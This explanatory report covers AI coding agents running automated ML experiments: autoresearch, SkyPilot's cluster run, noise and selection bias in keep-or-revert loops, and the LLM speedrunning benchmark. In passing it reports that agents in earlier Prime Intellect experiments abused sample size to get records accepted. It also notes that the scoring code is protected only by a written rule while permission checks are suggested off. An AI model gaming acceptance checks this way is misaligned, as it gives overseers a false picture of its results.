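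The first agents were unreliable at this work. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) tested them with *MLAgentBench*, a set of 13 tasks that ranged from classifying small images from a standard dataset to recent contests and research problems. The agent could read and edit files and run programs, and it succeeded if it improved on the starting result by at least 10%. In these tests, which date from 2023 and 2024, the best agent used Claude 3 Opus and succeeded in 37.5% of runs on average. Its success rate ranged from 100% on one well-known older dataset to 0% on some newer tasks. By March 2026, coding agents were dependable enough to leave running overnight, and Karpathy published a small program for running them this way.

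### One cycle of autoresearch

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files.

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Training data, tokenizer and the code that measures validation loss | Nobody |
| train.py | The target model, its optimizer and the training loop | The agent |
| program.md | Instructions to the agent, in ordinary English | The human |

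The measuring code is in prepare.py, which the rules forbid the agent to edit, so an agent that follows them can't lower its score by changing how it's calculated. But this is only a written rule, since Karpathy suggests turning off the agent's permission checks so it can work without interruption.

One cycle goes as follows, using a change that Karpathy's agent actually made.

1. The agent looks at the current script and picks an idea, in this case halving the batch size from 524,288 tokens to 262,144.
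2. It edits train.py and saves the new version in git, a program that stores every version of a file and can restore any of them.
3. It runs the script, which trains the target model for exactly five minutes, not counting the time needed to start up and compile.
4. It reads val_bpb, the validation loss in bits per byte, from the log.
5. If val_bpb is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the new version and makes its next edit to that. Otherwise it restores the old one. Halving the batch size lowered val_bpb, so the agent kept it.

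The loop gets through about 12 trials an hour, or about 100 overnight.

Bits per byte matters when comparing scripts with different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens, and the model trained with it has a loss of 4 bits per token. Another tokenizer splits the same text into 200 tokens, and its model has a loss of 5 bits per token. The second model looks worse per token, but both need 1,000 bits to encode the text, so both score 1.0 bits per byte.

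### Two days on nanochat

The public script is a simplified version of nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training small chat models. nanochat has its own speed benchmark, separate from the NanoGPT speedrun. It measures how long eight H100s take to train a model that outscores the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. OpenAI's original training run took 168 hours on 2019 hardware. In early March 2026, nanochat's record was 2.02 hours.

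Karpathy left a private version of autoresearch running for about two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells his post about the run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, and on 9 March the record fell to 1.80 hours, an 11% reduction.

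Most of that reduction came from training on less text. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the commands for both records, and they differ only in the amount of training text, which fell from 9.5 tokens per parameter to 8.7. The new script reached almost the same validation loss with 8% less text (0.71808, compared with 0.71854 before). Training on less text would alone have cut the time to about 1.85 hours, so the rest of the reduction presumably came from faster steps.

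Other accounts differ on the details of this run. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) attributes the speedup to a 10.5-hour session on the public script, but according to the leaderboard it came from the private version. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Tan) reports an interim count of 29 kept changes after 276 experiments on nanochat, more than the final 20. Either the two counts cover different runs or some of the changes failed a later check.

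### What the agent kept

A chart in Karpathy's repository shows one session on the public script, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 improvements. This table combines most of those improvements, as Tan lists them, with the main changes from the two-day nanochat run and a second nanochat round later that month.

| Kind of change | Public script, one session | nanochat |
|---|---|---|
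| Hyperparameter values | Batch size halved; learning rate lowered over the last 70% of training, not the last 50%; a 5% warmup; nine layers; two higher learning rates; more layers limited to nearby text, with "nearby" cut from half the context to an eighth; position-encoding base raised from 10,000 to 50,000; one initial weight cut from 0.1 to 0.05 | Optimizer averaging rates; weight-decay schedule; attention windows; initial weights |
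| Bug fixes | None listed | A missing multiplier in attention; missing regularization on one set of parameters |
| New mechanisms | None listed | Smear gate and backout connection, both in the second round |

Some of the gains on the public script, including the one from the warmup, did not reappear in Karpathy's next session.

The missing multiplier was a subtle error. A transformer scores every earlier token to decide how much attention each one gets. nanochat normalizes the vectors used to compute these scores, which limits how far apart the scores can be. If two tokens score 1 and 0, they get 73% and 27% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by 3 changes the split to 95% and 5%, so the model can concentrate on the token that matters. The other fix involved value embeddings, an extra table of learned numbers that feeds into attention. nanochat had nothing to keep those numbers from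 growing too large.

In a Hacker News (2026) discussion, Karpathy explained that for the second round he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the NanoGPT speedrun's repository. Following this hint, the agent did more tuning and also wrote code for two new components that helped. The smear gate mixes some of the previous token's representation into the current one, and the backout connection lets the model subtract an earlier layer's output before predicting. The record fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Both ideas were already public, so the agent's contribution was to select them and make them work in a different script.

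### Is this just hyperparameter tuning?

Fortune (2026) reports that some critics saw autoresearch as a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated model design that large labs had used for years. A commenter on Hacker News argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the agent's changes much faster "if properly parameterized". Karpathy called the comparison with hyperparameter tuning short-sighted, because the agent learns as it goes and can change any code. But he agreed that without more specific instructions the agent mostly does something like tuning, and he had considered naming the project "autotune".

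For the public script, the critics are largely right. Every change in the first column of the table is a new value for something the script already had, and Ferreira and colleagues found that TPE does at least as well on that script when it has a list of settings. But three of those values (the position-encoding base, the width of the short attention window and the initial weight) are set inside the model's code. Ferreira and colleagues' classical tuners could not have changed them, because they worked from 14 settings collected from the top of the script.

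The nanochat fixes are harder to explain as tuning. Bayesian optimization could find a good attention multiplier once somebody had added one to the script and given it a range. But nobody had noticed that the multiplier was missing, and noticing this was the main difficulty. The condition "properly parameterized" is met only if a person has already done this part. According to gu-log, Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking research.

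### Sixteen GPUs at once

SkyPilot, which makes a tool for running jobs on many cloud machines, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16 GPUs for the same task. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 returned valid results. The agent's use of Claude cost about $9 and the GPUs under $300.

| Experiments, approximately | Main changes | Best val_bpb at the end |
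|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Smaller batch, optimizer settings, weight decay | 0.981 (from 1.003) |
| 200–420 | A wider model | 0.977 |
| 420–560 | Settings retuned for the wider model | 0.975 |
| 560–700 | One setting of the Muon optimizer | 0.974 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | almost no change |

In SkyPilot's results, the first 200 experiments, mostly ordinary tuning, produced 0.022 of the total improvement of 0.029, and the wider model produced 0.004. These figures don't support SkyPilot's emphasis on the wider model, which it describes as worth more than all the optimizer tuning combined.

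SkyPilot's claim that 16 GPUs reached the same result nine times faster is based on a comparison with a simulated single-GPU search that would have taken about 72 hours. The cluster ran nine times as many experiments per hour, so the simulation appears to assume that both searches need the same number of trials. If so, the comparison can't show whether running trials in parallel reduced the number needed. The cluster also used more GPU time, since 16 GPUs running for eight hours is 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 72 for the single GPU.

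Other runs made similar progress with much less hardware. The 10.5-hour session that adlrocha describes used one H100 and improved val_bpb by 2.82%, compared with SkyPilot's 2.87%, although it started with findings from an earlier session. *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) reports that an agent ran 198 experiments in 24 hours, kept 29 changes, and achieved a 2.3% improvement.

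### What the five-minute limit rewards

With a fixed five-minute limit on training, the agent can change the model or batch size and still compare results fairly on one machine. But a faster GPU completes more training steps in that time, so the same script scores better. Karpathy acknowledges that results from different hardware are not comparable. The default script scored about 0.991 on the H200 that Ferreira and colleagues used, while SkyPilot's baseline was 1.003. That 0.012 gap is nearly as large as the improvement from 24 hours of tuning with TPE.

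SkyPilot's cluster had 13 H100s and three faster H200s, and the agent noticed that identical scripts scored about 0.005 better on the H200s. It began to test ideas on the H100s and rerun the best ones on the H200s. This was sensible because some settings ranked differently on the two GPUs. Lowering the learning rate to 3% of its peak sometimes beat lowering it to 5% on an H100, but consistently lost on an H200.

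The hardware difference also casts doubt on some of the later gains in SkyPilot's table. SkyPilot labels the 0.975 as an H200 result but doesn't say which GPU produced the 0.977 before it. If that was an H100, the faster GPU could account for the whole improvement.

The five-minute limit also affects which changes look good. Halving the batch size was the largest gain in the session adlrocha describes, because smaller batches allow more steps in five minutes. Karpathy had instead doubled the batch size, to about a million tokens, for a 26-layer nanochat model that trained for almost three hours. An agent that optimizes a five-minute run may therefore find a recipe that isn't the best one for a longer run.

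### Changes that help only together

The keep-or-revert rule is a greedy search, so it accepts only changes that help immediately. Suppose the best val_bpb so far is 0.980. A wider model scores 0.982 because the learning rate is too high for it, so the agent reverts the change. A lower learning rate on the original model scores 0.981, so the agent reverts that too. The two changes together might have scored 0.976, but the agent will try them together only if it suspects that they interact.

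The agent can't test every pair of changes. At 12 trials an hour, the 190 pairs from twenty possible changes would take about 16 hours, and the 4,950 pairs from a hundred would take 17 days. The agent therefore has to guess which changes belong together, and its knowledge of neural networks can help. The loop allows several changes in one edit. When Karpathy's agent added a ninth layer to the public script, it also lowered the aspect ratio to 57. The script sets the model's width by multiplying the aspect ratio by the number of layers, so the extra layer would otherwise have made the model wider. Lowering the ratio kept the width at 512, so the agent tested the effect of depth alone.

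More GPUs make combinations easier to test. SkyPilot's agent ran batches of 10 to 13 trials, enough to try three values of weight decay with four learning rates in one five-minute wave. It also compared six model widths at once. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one GPU might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no improvement and moved on. But as a Hacker News commenter pointed out, an agent with one GPU could run the same dozen trials one after another and wait for all the results before choosing. This would take about an hour instead of five minutes.

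## How can a real improvement be told from a lucky run?

Some edits survive a keep-or-revert loop by luck, because the loss varies from run to run even when the script doesn't change. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people now compete over tenths of a second, random variation between runs can be as large as the gain from a good idea.

### Why the same script gives different losses

A training script makes random choices, such as the model's initial parameters, using a number called the seed, and changing the seed slightly changes the loss. Three Yale students measured this seed noise while preparing a record for the wall-clock track. *modded nanoGPT WR*, by one of the students (djdumpling, 2026), reports that ten runs of the existing record script averaged a validation loss of 3.27941, with a standard deviation of 0.00145. When the students shortened the schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410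 and changed nothing else, the average loss rose by 0.00375. At that rate, one standard deviation of seed noise is as large as the effect of removing about 12 training steps.

Fixing the seed removes most of this variation, but computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can still change the result. A computer that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examines PyTorch options that fix this order. These options don't help across hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*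 (2024) notes that an H100 and an older V100 can still produce different models from the same script.

Tiny differences grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial parameters produced a vastly different final model. Two such models can disagree on many individual predictions and still have nearly the same average loss. Prime Intellect found that rerunning a speedrun script with the same seed moved the loss much less than changing the seed did.

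### Eight runs and a margin

In its August 2026 experiment, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if eight runs averaged below 3.27859, although the target was 3.28. It set the margin so that luck alone would pass about once in a thousand attempts. The noise of a single run follows from these numbers. An average of eight runs varies √8 times less than one run, and a normal variable falls 3.09 standard deviations below its mean once in a thousand times. So

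3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141 = 3.09 × σ / √8,

which gives σ ≈ 0.0013, close to what the Yale students measured on the other track.

The margin matches the optimizer track's rule, which *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives as (3.28 − mean) × √n ≥ 0.004, where n is the number of runs. A single run would have to reach 3.276, while 31 runs would have to average only 3.2793.

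A recipe that truly reaches the target can easily fail this test. With σ = 0.0013, the chances of passing with eight runs are as follows.

| True average loss | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.2800 | 0.1% |
| 3.2795 | 2% |
| 3.2790 | 19% |
| 3.2785 | 58% |
| 3.2780 | 90% |

To pass reliably, an agent therefore has to train for some extra steps. The public leaderboard accepted Prime Intellect's starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 under the company's own test. The earlier pass may have been lucky, or the two set-ups may have differed.

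The one-in-a-thousand figure holds only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Suppose an agent has a recipe with a true average of exactly 3.28, adds runs one at a time up to 40, and claims a record as soon as the results satisfy the formula. It would succeed about 1% of the time, ten times the intended rate. Prime Intellect fixed both the seeds and the number of runs because agents in its earlier experiments had abused the sample size. Even with a fixed number of runs, an agent that submits 100 such recipes has about a 10% chance of having at least one accepted.

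The margin also assumes that every recipe is equally noisy. One of the Yale students' ideas, training on short sequences first and longer ones later, raised the standard deviation to 0.0023. With that much noise, a recipe with a true average of 3.28 would pass about 4% of the time. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) treats this as the weak point of any noisy contest, because contestants' own code determines how noisy their scores are.

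### The best of 100 useless edits

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits that have no effect, trains each one once, and reports the best. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With σ = 0.0013, the winning edit looks 0.0033 better than it is. By the Yale students' figures, that equals about 26 steps, almost as much as the 30-step cut in their record.

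The bias from picking the best candidate grows quickly with the first few candidates and then more slowly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives it as 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four candidates and 1.77 for the best of 16.

In a keep-or-revert loop, luck looks like steady progress. If an agent tries 100 useless edits after a starting run, it will get a new best score by chance about four times on average and keep those edits. Each lucky score then becomes the one to beat. If that score is 2.5 standard deviations too good, an edit with a real benefit of one standard deviation has only a 7% chance of beating it. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in and found signs of it when language models rewrote their own instructions, although they did not isolate the cause.

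Rerunning the current best for every comparison prevents lock-in, but a useless edit then wins about half the time. Zanolini and Le tested this with an edit that only renamed a variable, and a single-run check accepted it in 8 of 20 attempts.

Selection exaggerates real improvements too. Suppose an edit has a true gain μ, the loop accepts it if the measured gain is at least δ, and the measured gain has a standard deviation s. Zanolini and Le show that the average measured gain of an accepted edit is

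μ + s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (δ − μ) / s,

with φ and Φ as in the formula for expected improvement. On the speedrun, comparing one run with one other gives s = 0.0013 × √2 = 0.0018. If the loop accepts anything above zero, an edit with a true gain of 0.001 will show an average gain of 0.0019 when it gets in. Adding up the gains in an agent's log can therefore badly overstate its progress. In a contest that Zanolini and Le simulated, with much noisier training runs, the logged gains came to more than twice the true total.

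*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) puts the noise in Karpathy's autoresearch script at about 0.001 val_bpb. The early gains in the published sessions are far larger than this, but the late ones often aren't. For example, SkyPilot ran 140 experiments in a phase that improved the best score from 0.975 to 0.974. Selection would also explain why the gain from Karpathy's warmup setting didn't reappear in his next session.

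### What the remedies cost

The standard remedy is to rerun the winners and count only the new runs, which are free of selection bias. In Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment, about 10,000 runs on the optimizer track took about 14,000 GPU-hours, an average of 1.4 each, though the agents cut some runs short. At that rate, testing 100 edits once each would take about 140 GPU-hours, and each rerun would add about 1.4.

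| Procedure | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Run each edit once | 100 | 140 |
| Run each once, then the best five eight more times | 140 | 196 |
| Run each edit eight times | 800 | 1,120 |

The second procedure gives an unbiased estimate for the five finalists with few extra runs, but it discards many good edits in the first round. If one edit has a real gain of 0.001 and the other 99 do nothing, the good edit has only about a 20% chance of reaching the top five. Running every edit eight times would raise that to about 70%. The Yale students ran each idea once, eliminated about a third, and then ran the rest eight times. Gao and colleagues' agents require a second seed only when a gain falls within the noise. This adds few runs, but a useless edit has up to a 50% chance of passing the second run too.

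Small gains take many runs to confirm. An experimenter needs about 21 runs of each of two recipes to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.001 between them at the 5% significance level. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many runs.

Running both recipes on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If some seeds give both recipes a good start, subtracting one recipe's loss from the other's on each seed removes that shared luck. The variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two recipes' losses across seeds. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of runs needed by a factor of ten. Several of the models that Prime Intellect tested found this method and rebuilt their screening around it.

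But an agent has to measure the correlation between same-seed runs of the original and edited recipes before relying on it. The small difference between reruns on one seed shows only that the seed has a similar effect each time when the recipe is unchanged. An edit that adds randomly initialized parameters may change every later random number, so the original and edited runs share little of their randomness. An agent that screens many edits on one seed may also select those that happen to suit that seed, so the final test needs new seeds.

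Fresh validation data can reveal another kind of luck. Every trial in these loops uses the same validation text, so after thousands of trials the surviving edits may suit that text in particular. Hu and Tang measured this effect with language models that refined their own instructions. With 16 test questions used repeatedly, the final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The speedrun's validation text is far longer, so the bias should be much smaller. Checking for it takes little compute, because it only requires scoring finished models on new text, but it doesn't reduce seed noise.

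Agents can also test the final recipe by removing one component at a time and checking whether the result gets worse. In May, Prime Intellect's agents spent about 5% of their runs on this. A thorough round on one recipe, which also retuned some settings, saved about 20 steps because some components had been making the result worse.

It is less clear how much strict acceptance rules improve the final result. *PACE* (2026) reports that self-modifying agents that kept every apparent improvement made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of these were false, while agents using any of several statistical tests made fewer than one change. The false changes lowered the weakest agent's accuracy by about five points. Hu and Tang didn't find such a loss in their pre-registered runs, and over a whole run, none of the stricter rules they tried beat the simple rule of keeping any change that scores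 better. A strict rule makes the reported gain trustworthy, but it can also reject real gains that a looser search would have built on.

### Reaching the target and beating the record

The Yale students' record shows how the conclusion drawn from one set of runs can depend on the question. The students added a small learnable correction to the model's attention layers and shortened training by 30 steps. Ten runs of the new script averaged 3.27865, with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The p-values below, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, are the chance of a result at least this good if there were no real difference.

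| Question | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new script reach the target? | 3.28 | 0.0014 |
| Does it end with a lower loss than the old record? | 3.27941 | about 0.1 |
| Does the correction help when both scripts train for 1,410 steps? | 3.28316 | below 0.000001 |

djdumpling gives p = 0.0014 for the second comparison, but that value belongs to the first. The evidence that the new script ends with a lower loss than the old one is weak.

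A new record has to reach the same target sooner. On the students' machine, the new script took 79.85 seconds and the old one took 80.40, a gap of more than seven times its standard error. The comparison at equal length is the most informative about the idea itself, because it changes only the correction. Many submissions leave it out, since the rules require only the first test.

### Do small gains survive in larger models?

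Even a well-established gain has been shown only on the model where it was measured. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from the speedrun will scale.

In Karpathy's nanochat run, the best-known test of an agent's changes, the agent found about 20 changes using a 12-layer model. Together, they also sped up training of a 24-layer model. But the leaderboard compares only complete recipes, so some of the changes may have done nothing at 24 layers, or made things worse.

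Muon has passed a much harder test, in models with thousands of times as many parameters that trained on trillions of tokens. PhysMuon, a variant from the physics group of Hu and colleagues, has been tested at a smaller scale. Among other changes, it keeps both a fast and a slow average of past gradients. After 3,250 steps, its loss was 0.011 lower than Muon's on the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model and 0.018 lower on a 302-million-parameter model. Both gaps are many times the seed noise. The gap was wider on the larger model, but that model is only 2.4 times as large, and it was further from fully trained because it ran for the same number of steps.

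Hyperparameter values are less likely to transfer than mechanisms, because the best value often depends on model size. According to a copy of nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, Karpathy doubled the batch size for his 26-layer model because the old value suited 12 layers and larger models work better with larger batches. He then had the script calculate the batch size from the depth, a rule that can transfer to models of other sizes.

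Short runs can also make good ideas look bad. The Yale students tried AdEMAMix, an optimizer with a slow running average that gives each new gradient a weight of about one part in 10,000. After 1,440 steps, that average has reached only 13% of its full weight. PhysMuon's slow average covers about 67 steps, so it has time to work. The students also tried starting with short sequences. This made individual steps faster, but the script had to recompile each time the length changed, which took more time than the shorter sequences saved. In a training run that lasts weeks, a few extra compilations would hardly matter.

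## Can agents recreate published speedrun records?

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (Zhao et al., NeurIPS 2025) is the main test of whether agents can recreate published speedrun records. None of the four language models tested recovered half of the human speedup on average, even with detailed descriptions of what to change. All four models are now old, and nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models.

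### Nineteen steps between records

By May 2025 the speedrun had 21 records, and each task covers one step from a record to the next. Zhao and colleagues used 19 of the 20 steps, leaving out the one that came only from upgrading PyTorch. The 19 vary widely in size and kind, as these five show.

| Step | Training time, in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 to 2 | 45 to 31.4 | Retuned learning rate and a new way of encoding word positions |
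| Record 2 to 3 | 31.4 to 24.9 | The Muon optimizer |
| Record 11 to 12 | 7.2 to 5.03 | FlexAttention, with a much longer context |
| Record 17 to 18 | 3.57 to 3.4 | A limit on the model's output scores cut from 30 to 15 |
| Record 20 to 21 | 2.992 to 2.933 | A smaller batch |

The agent receives the complete script of the earlier record and instructions to reach the speedrun's target loss as quickly as possible. It may not change the data files or the log format, or install new software.

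In one version of each task, that is all the agent gets. In the others, it also gets a hint describing the next record, in one or more of three forms. The pseudocode hint outlines the new code in a mix of English and programming notation and leaves out most implementation details. The text hint explains what changed and why it helped. The mini-paper presents the same change as a short research article, with an abstract, a method section and its own pseudocode. Zhao and colleagues tested each hint alone, pseudocode with text, and all three together.

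DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models in the test, drafted the hints from the human scripts and change logs. The researchers then checked and corrected them, but the hints that Zhao and colleagues print for the first task still contain mistakes. The text hint describes an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, when it is 20%. The mini-paper includes results for a 355-million-parameter model, although this track trains only the 124-million-parameter one. R1 probably made those results up. An agent that follows a hint and still fails may therefore have been working from a poor description.

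### Measuring the recovered speedup

The score is the fraction of speedup recovered, or FSR:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new),

where t_old is the training time of the script the agent starts from, t_new is the time of the next human record, and t_agent is the time of the agent's script. For the step from record 11 to record 12, the human contestants saved 7.2 − 5.03 = 2.17 minutes. Some possible results for an agent are as follows.

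| Agent's training time, in minutes | Time saved | FSR |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (no change) | 0 | 0% |
| 6.5 | 0.7 | 32% |
| 5.03 | 2.17 | 100% |
| 4.8 | 2.4 | 111% |

Zhao and colleagues measured t_old and t_new by rerunning the human scripts on their own machines, and the times were close to the official ones.

An agent's overall score is its average FSR over the 19 tasks, so every step counts equally, even though the first saved 13.6 minutes and the last about 3.5 seconds. On the last task, a timing error of two seconds would change the FSR by more than 50 percentage points. A search that keeps the fastest of many attempts also tends to select lucky timings, which should raise scores on the late tasks. Yet the agents tended to do worse on the later records, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the more complex changes those records needed.

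### Five ways to spend 20 attempts

In each attempt, the language model edits the script, a program runs it for up to an hour, and the language model then summarizes the log, noting the training time and any errors. Prompts for later attempts can include summaries of recent failures.

Each search was limited to 20 attempts. Zhao and colleagues compared five ways to use them, most of which extend AIDE, an existing program that searches through versions of a script.

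| Search method | First attempts | Later attempts | Repairs crashed scripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 separate edits of the starting script | None | No |
| Tree | One edit | Three new versions at a time of the fastest script so far | No |
| Forest | Three edits | Three new versions at a time of the fastest script so far | No |
| AIDE | Three edits | One new version at a time | Yes, on about half of the later steps |
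| Multi-AIDE | Three edits | Three new versions at a time | Yes, on about half of the later steps |

The models were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study covered every combination of 19 tasks, six hint conditions, five search methods and four models, with three repeats of each, for a total of 6,840 searches. The searches averaged about ten hours each on eight GPUs, or roughly 547,000 GPU-hours in total.

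### How much the agents recovered

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20% of the human speedup. For agents with hints, this table averages Zhao and colleagues' reported scores over the five search methods.

| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 24% | 34% |
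| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 23% |

The best result was 46%, from o3-mini with all three hints and the multi-AIDE search. Some of that may be luck, because it is the highest of 100 combinations of model, hints and search method, and o3-mini scored between 24% and 39% with the same hints and the other four methods. Its results with pseudocode are more dependable, since they ranged only from 40% to 43% across the five search methods.

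Knowing the idea at least doubled o3-mini's score, but the model still recovered less than half of the speedup. Most of the difficulty seems to have been turning the idea into working, fast code, though some of the shortfall may come from details that the pseudocode left out.

FSR measures only speed, so an agent can score well with a change unrelated to the human one. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues used a model that turns code into lists of numbers, with similar programs getting similar lists, to measure how far each agent's script had moved towards the next human record. This similarity explained at most 27% of the variation in FSR for any combination of model and hint condition, and usually less than 10%. In a second check, R1 compared both sets of changes and estimated what fraction of the human ones the agent had reproduced. Agents that scored higher on this check clearly tended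 to have higher FSRs. A high FSR is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the agent reproduced the human changes.

### When more help made things worse

R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it broke the script while trying to make the complex changes in the hint. Without a hint, R1 often left the script almost unchanged, which gains little but is unlikely to break it.

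This can't be the whole explanation, because all three hints together describe the same complex change, and with them R1's average rose to 34%. Perhaps one hint was enough for R1 to attempt a large change but not to finish it, and each of the three supplied details the others left out.

Unlike R1, o3-mini did worse with extra text. Adding the text hint to the pseudocode lowered its average from 41% to 33%. The mini-paper alone gave only 16%, although Zhao and colleagues had prompted R1 to include the pseudocode in it. They suggest that o3-mini handles long prompts less well. Mistakes in the longer hints could also have hurt its results, but R1 improved despite the same mistakes.

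FlexAttention gave a similar result. This PyTorch feature lets a programmer define a custom attention pattern that still runs fast on a GPU. PyTorch released it in August 2024, possibly too late for R1 and o3-mini to have learned about it in training. Both models did badly on the step to record 12, which depends on FlexAttention, so Zhao and colleagues added the text of a blog post that explains it with examples.

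| Model | FSR without the blog post | FSR with the blog post |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 6% |

The documentation didn't help. Both scores fell slightly, and o3-mini's drop amounts to about five seconds of training time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble using knowledge that was not in their training data. Prompt length doesn't explain the result well, since R1 had benefited from longer hints. Another possibility is that the blog post addressed only part of the problem. The record also lengthened contexts from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000, so knowing how to call FlexAttention would not have been enough.

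Missing knowledge of FlexAttention can't account for the low overall scores. Zhao and colleagues note in their conference slides that records 12 to 14 all use this feature, but even if o3-mini had scored zero on those three tasks, its average with pseudocode on the other 16 would be only 49%.

### Why fresh attempts did so well

Zhao and colleagues found that with single hints, a flat search, in which the agent makes 20 unrelated attempts, generally matched or beat more elaborate methods, such as improving the best script step by step. The averages below, calculated from their scores, cover all four models.

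| Search method | With one hint | With two or three hints |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 17% | 22% |
| Tree | 17% | 23% |
| Forest | 16% | 26% |
| AIDE | 17% | 29% |
| Multi-AIDE | 20% | 28% |

With one hint, only multi-AIDE did better than flat search. A likely reason is that a hint describes the whole change, which leaves little to build up gradually. If each fresh attempt has a 5% chance of getting the change right, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. A search that always continues from the fastest script may instead spend its attempts improving one that contains only the easy part of the change.

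With two or three hints, flat search fell behind, especially for o3-mini. With all three hints, o3-mini scored 24% using flat search and 46% using multi-AIDE. Simple repeated sampling is a strong baseline on this benchmark, but more elaborate search sometimes did better.

### Crashed, unimproved and improved attempts

Zhao and colleagues sorted every attempt by whether the script crashed, ran no faster than the version it came from, or ran faster. They chart each group's share and describe the main differences in words.

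Flat search produced a larger share of crashes than the other methods, which suggests that a model's first try at a change was usually broken. In the other searches, most scripts that ran were faster than the versions they came from, except with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of these gains must have been small, because the agents recovered so little of the human speedup.

Claude's scripts crashed most often, and the share that crashed grew as its searches went on, until broken scripts outnumbered working ones. R1's scripts crashed more under the two AIDE methods, which spend some attempts on repairs, so R1 seems to have been poor at fixing its own mistakes. Gemini's scripts crashed least, but it recovered only about a fifth of the speedup. Zhao and colleagues think it wrote safer code and failed to implement the faster methods in the hints correctly.

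Claude's results also varied widely between runs, which its average doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues calculated the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. By this measure, both Claude and Gemini were close to zero, behind R1. Claude's better averages came from a minority of runs that worked very well. Its ordinary average was comparable to o3-mini's only with the mini-paper; with pseudocode, o3-mini recovered three times as much. In explaining Claude's results, the paper calls the two averages comparable without making this distinction.

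### Building on its own code

In the main tests, the agent starts every task from a human-written script, so a mistake on one record doesn't affect the next. In research, mistakes usually do carry over, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a cumulative test in which the agent had to build on the code it had written for the previous record. They used o3-mini with multi-AIDE and all three hints, the highest-scoring combination in the main tests, and averaged three runs.

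| Target | FSR when building on its own code | FSR when starting from the human script |
|---|---|---|
| Record 2 | About 60% | The same task |
| Record 3 (Muon) | About 20% | About 60% |
| Record 4 (improvements to Muon) | None | Not given for this comparison |

The 60% for record 3 comes from a test in which o3-mini had only the text hint. It recovered three times as much with less help but a better starting script.

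It's unclear how far the agent fell behind, because the paper doesn't specify which starting time it used to calculate these scores. If the agent recovered 60% of the first speedup, its script would take about 36.8 minutes, compared with 31.4 for the human one. If the next score is measured from the human time, as in the FSR formula, 20% means a script that takes 30.1 minutes. The agent would then have saved almost seven minutes, slightly more than Muon saved the human contestants. If the score is measured from the agent's own time, 20% means about 34.5 minutes, a saving of just over two minutes. The smaller saving is more plausible, since o3-mini saved only about four minutes on the same task when it started from the human script.

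The hints may have made the cumulative test harder. Each one describes the difference between two human scripts. If the agent's script lacks something the earlier human record already had, the next hint doesn't mention it, and instructions written for the human code may not fit the agent's. An agent that could also look back at earlier hints, or spend some attempts repairing its old code, might have done better.

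### Where results stand now

The best published score on the benchmark still appears to be o3-mini's 46%. That score reflects what early-2025 models could do in 20 attempts with a fairly simple harness, and is a poor guide to current agents. Newer models have probably seen all 21 records in training, which would contaminate their results. Contamination matters less for the 2025 results, because the four models did badly even on records they might have seen.

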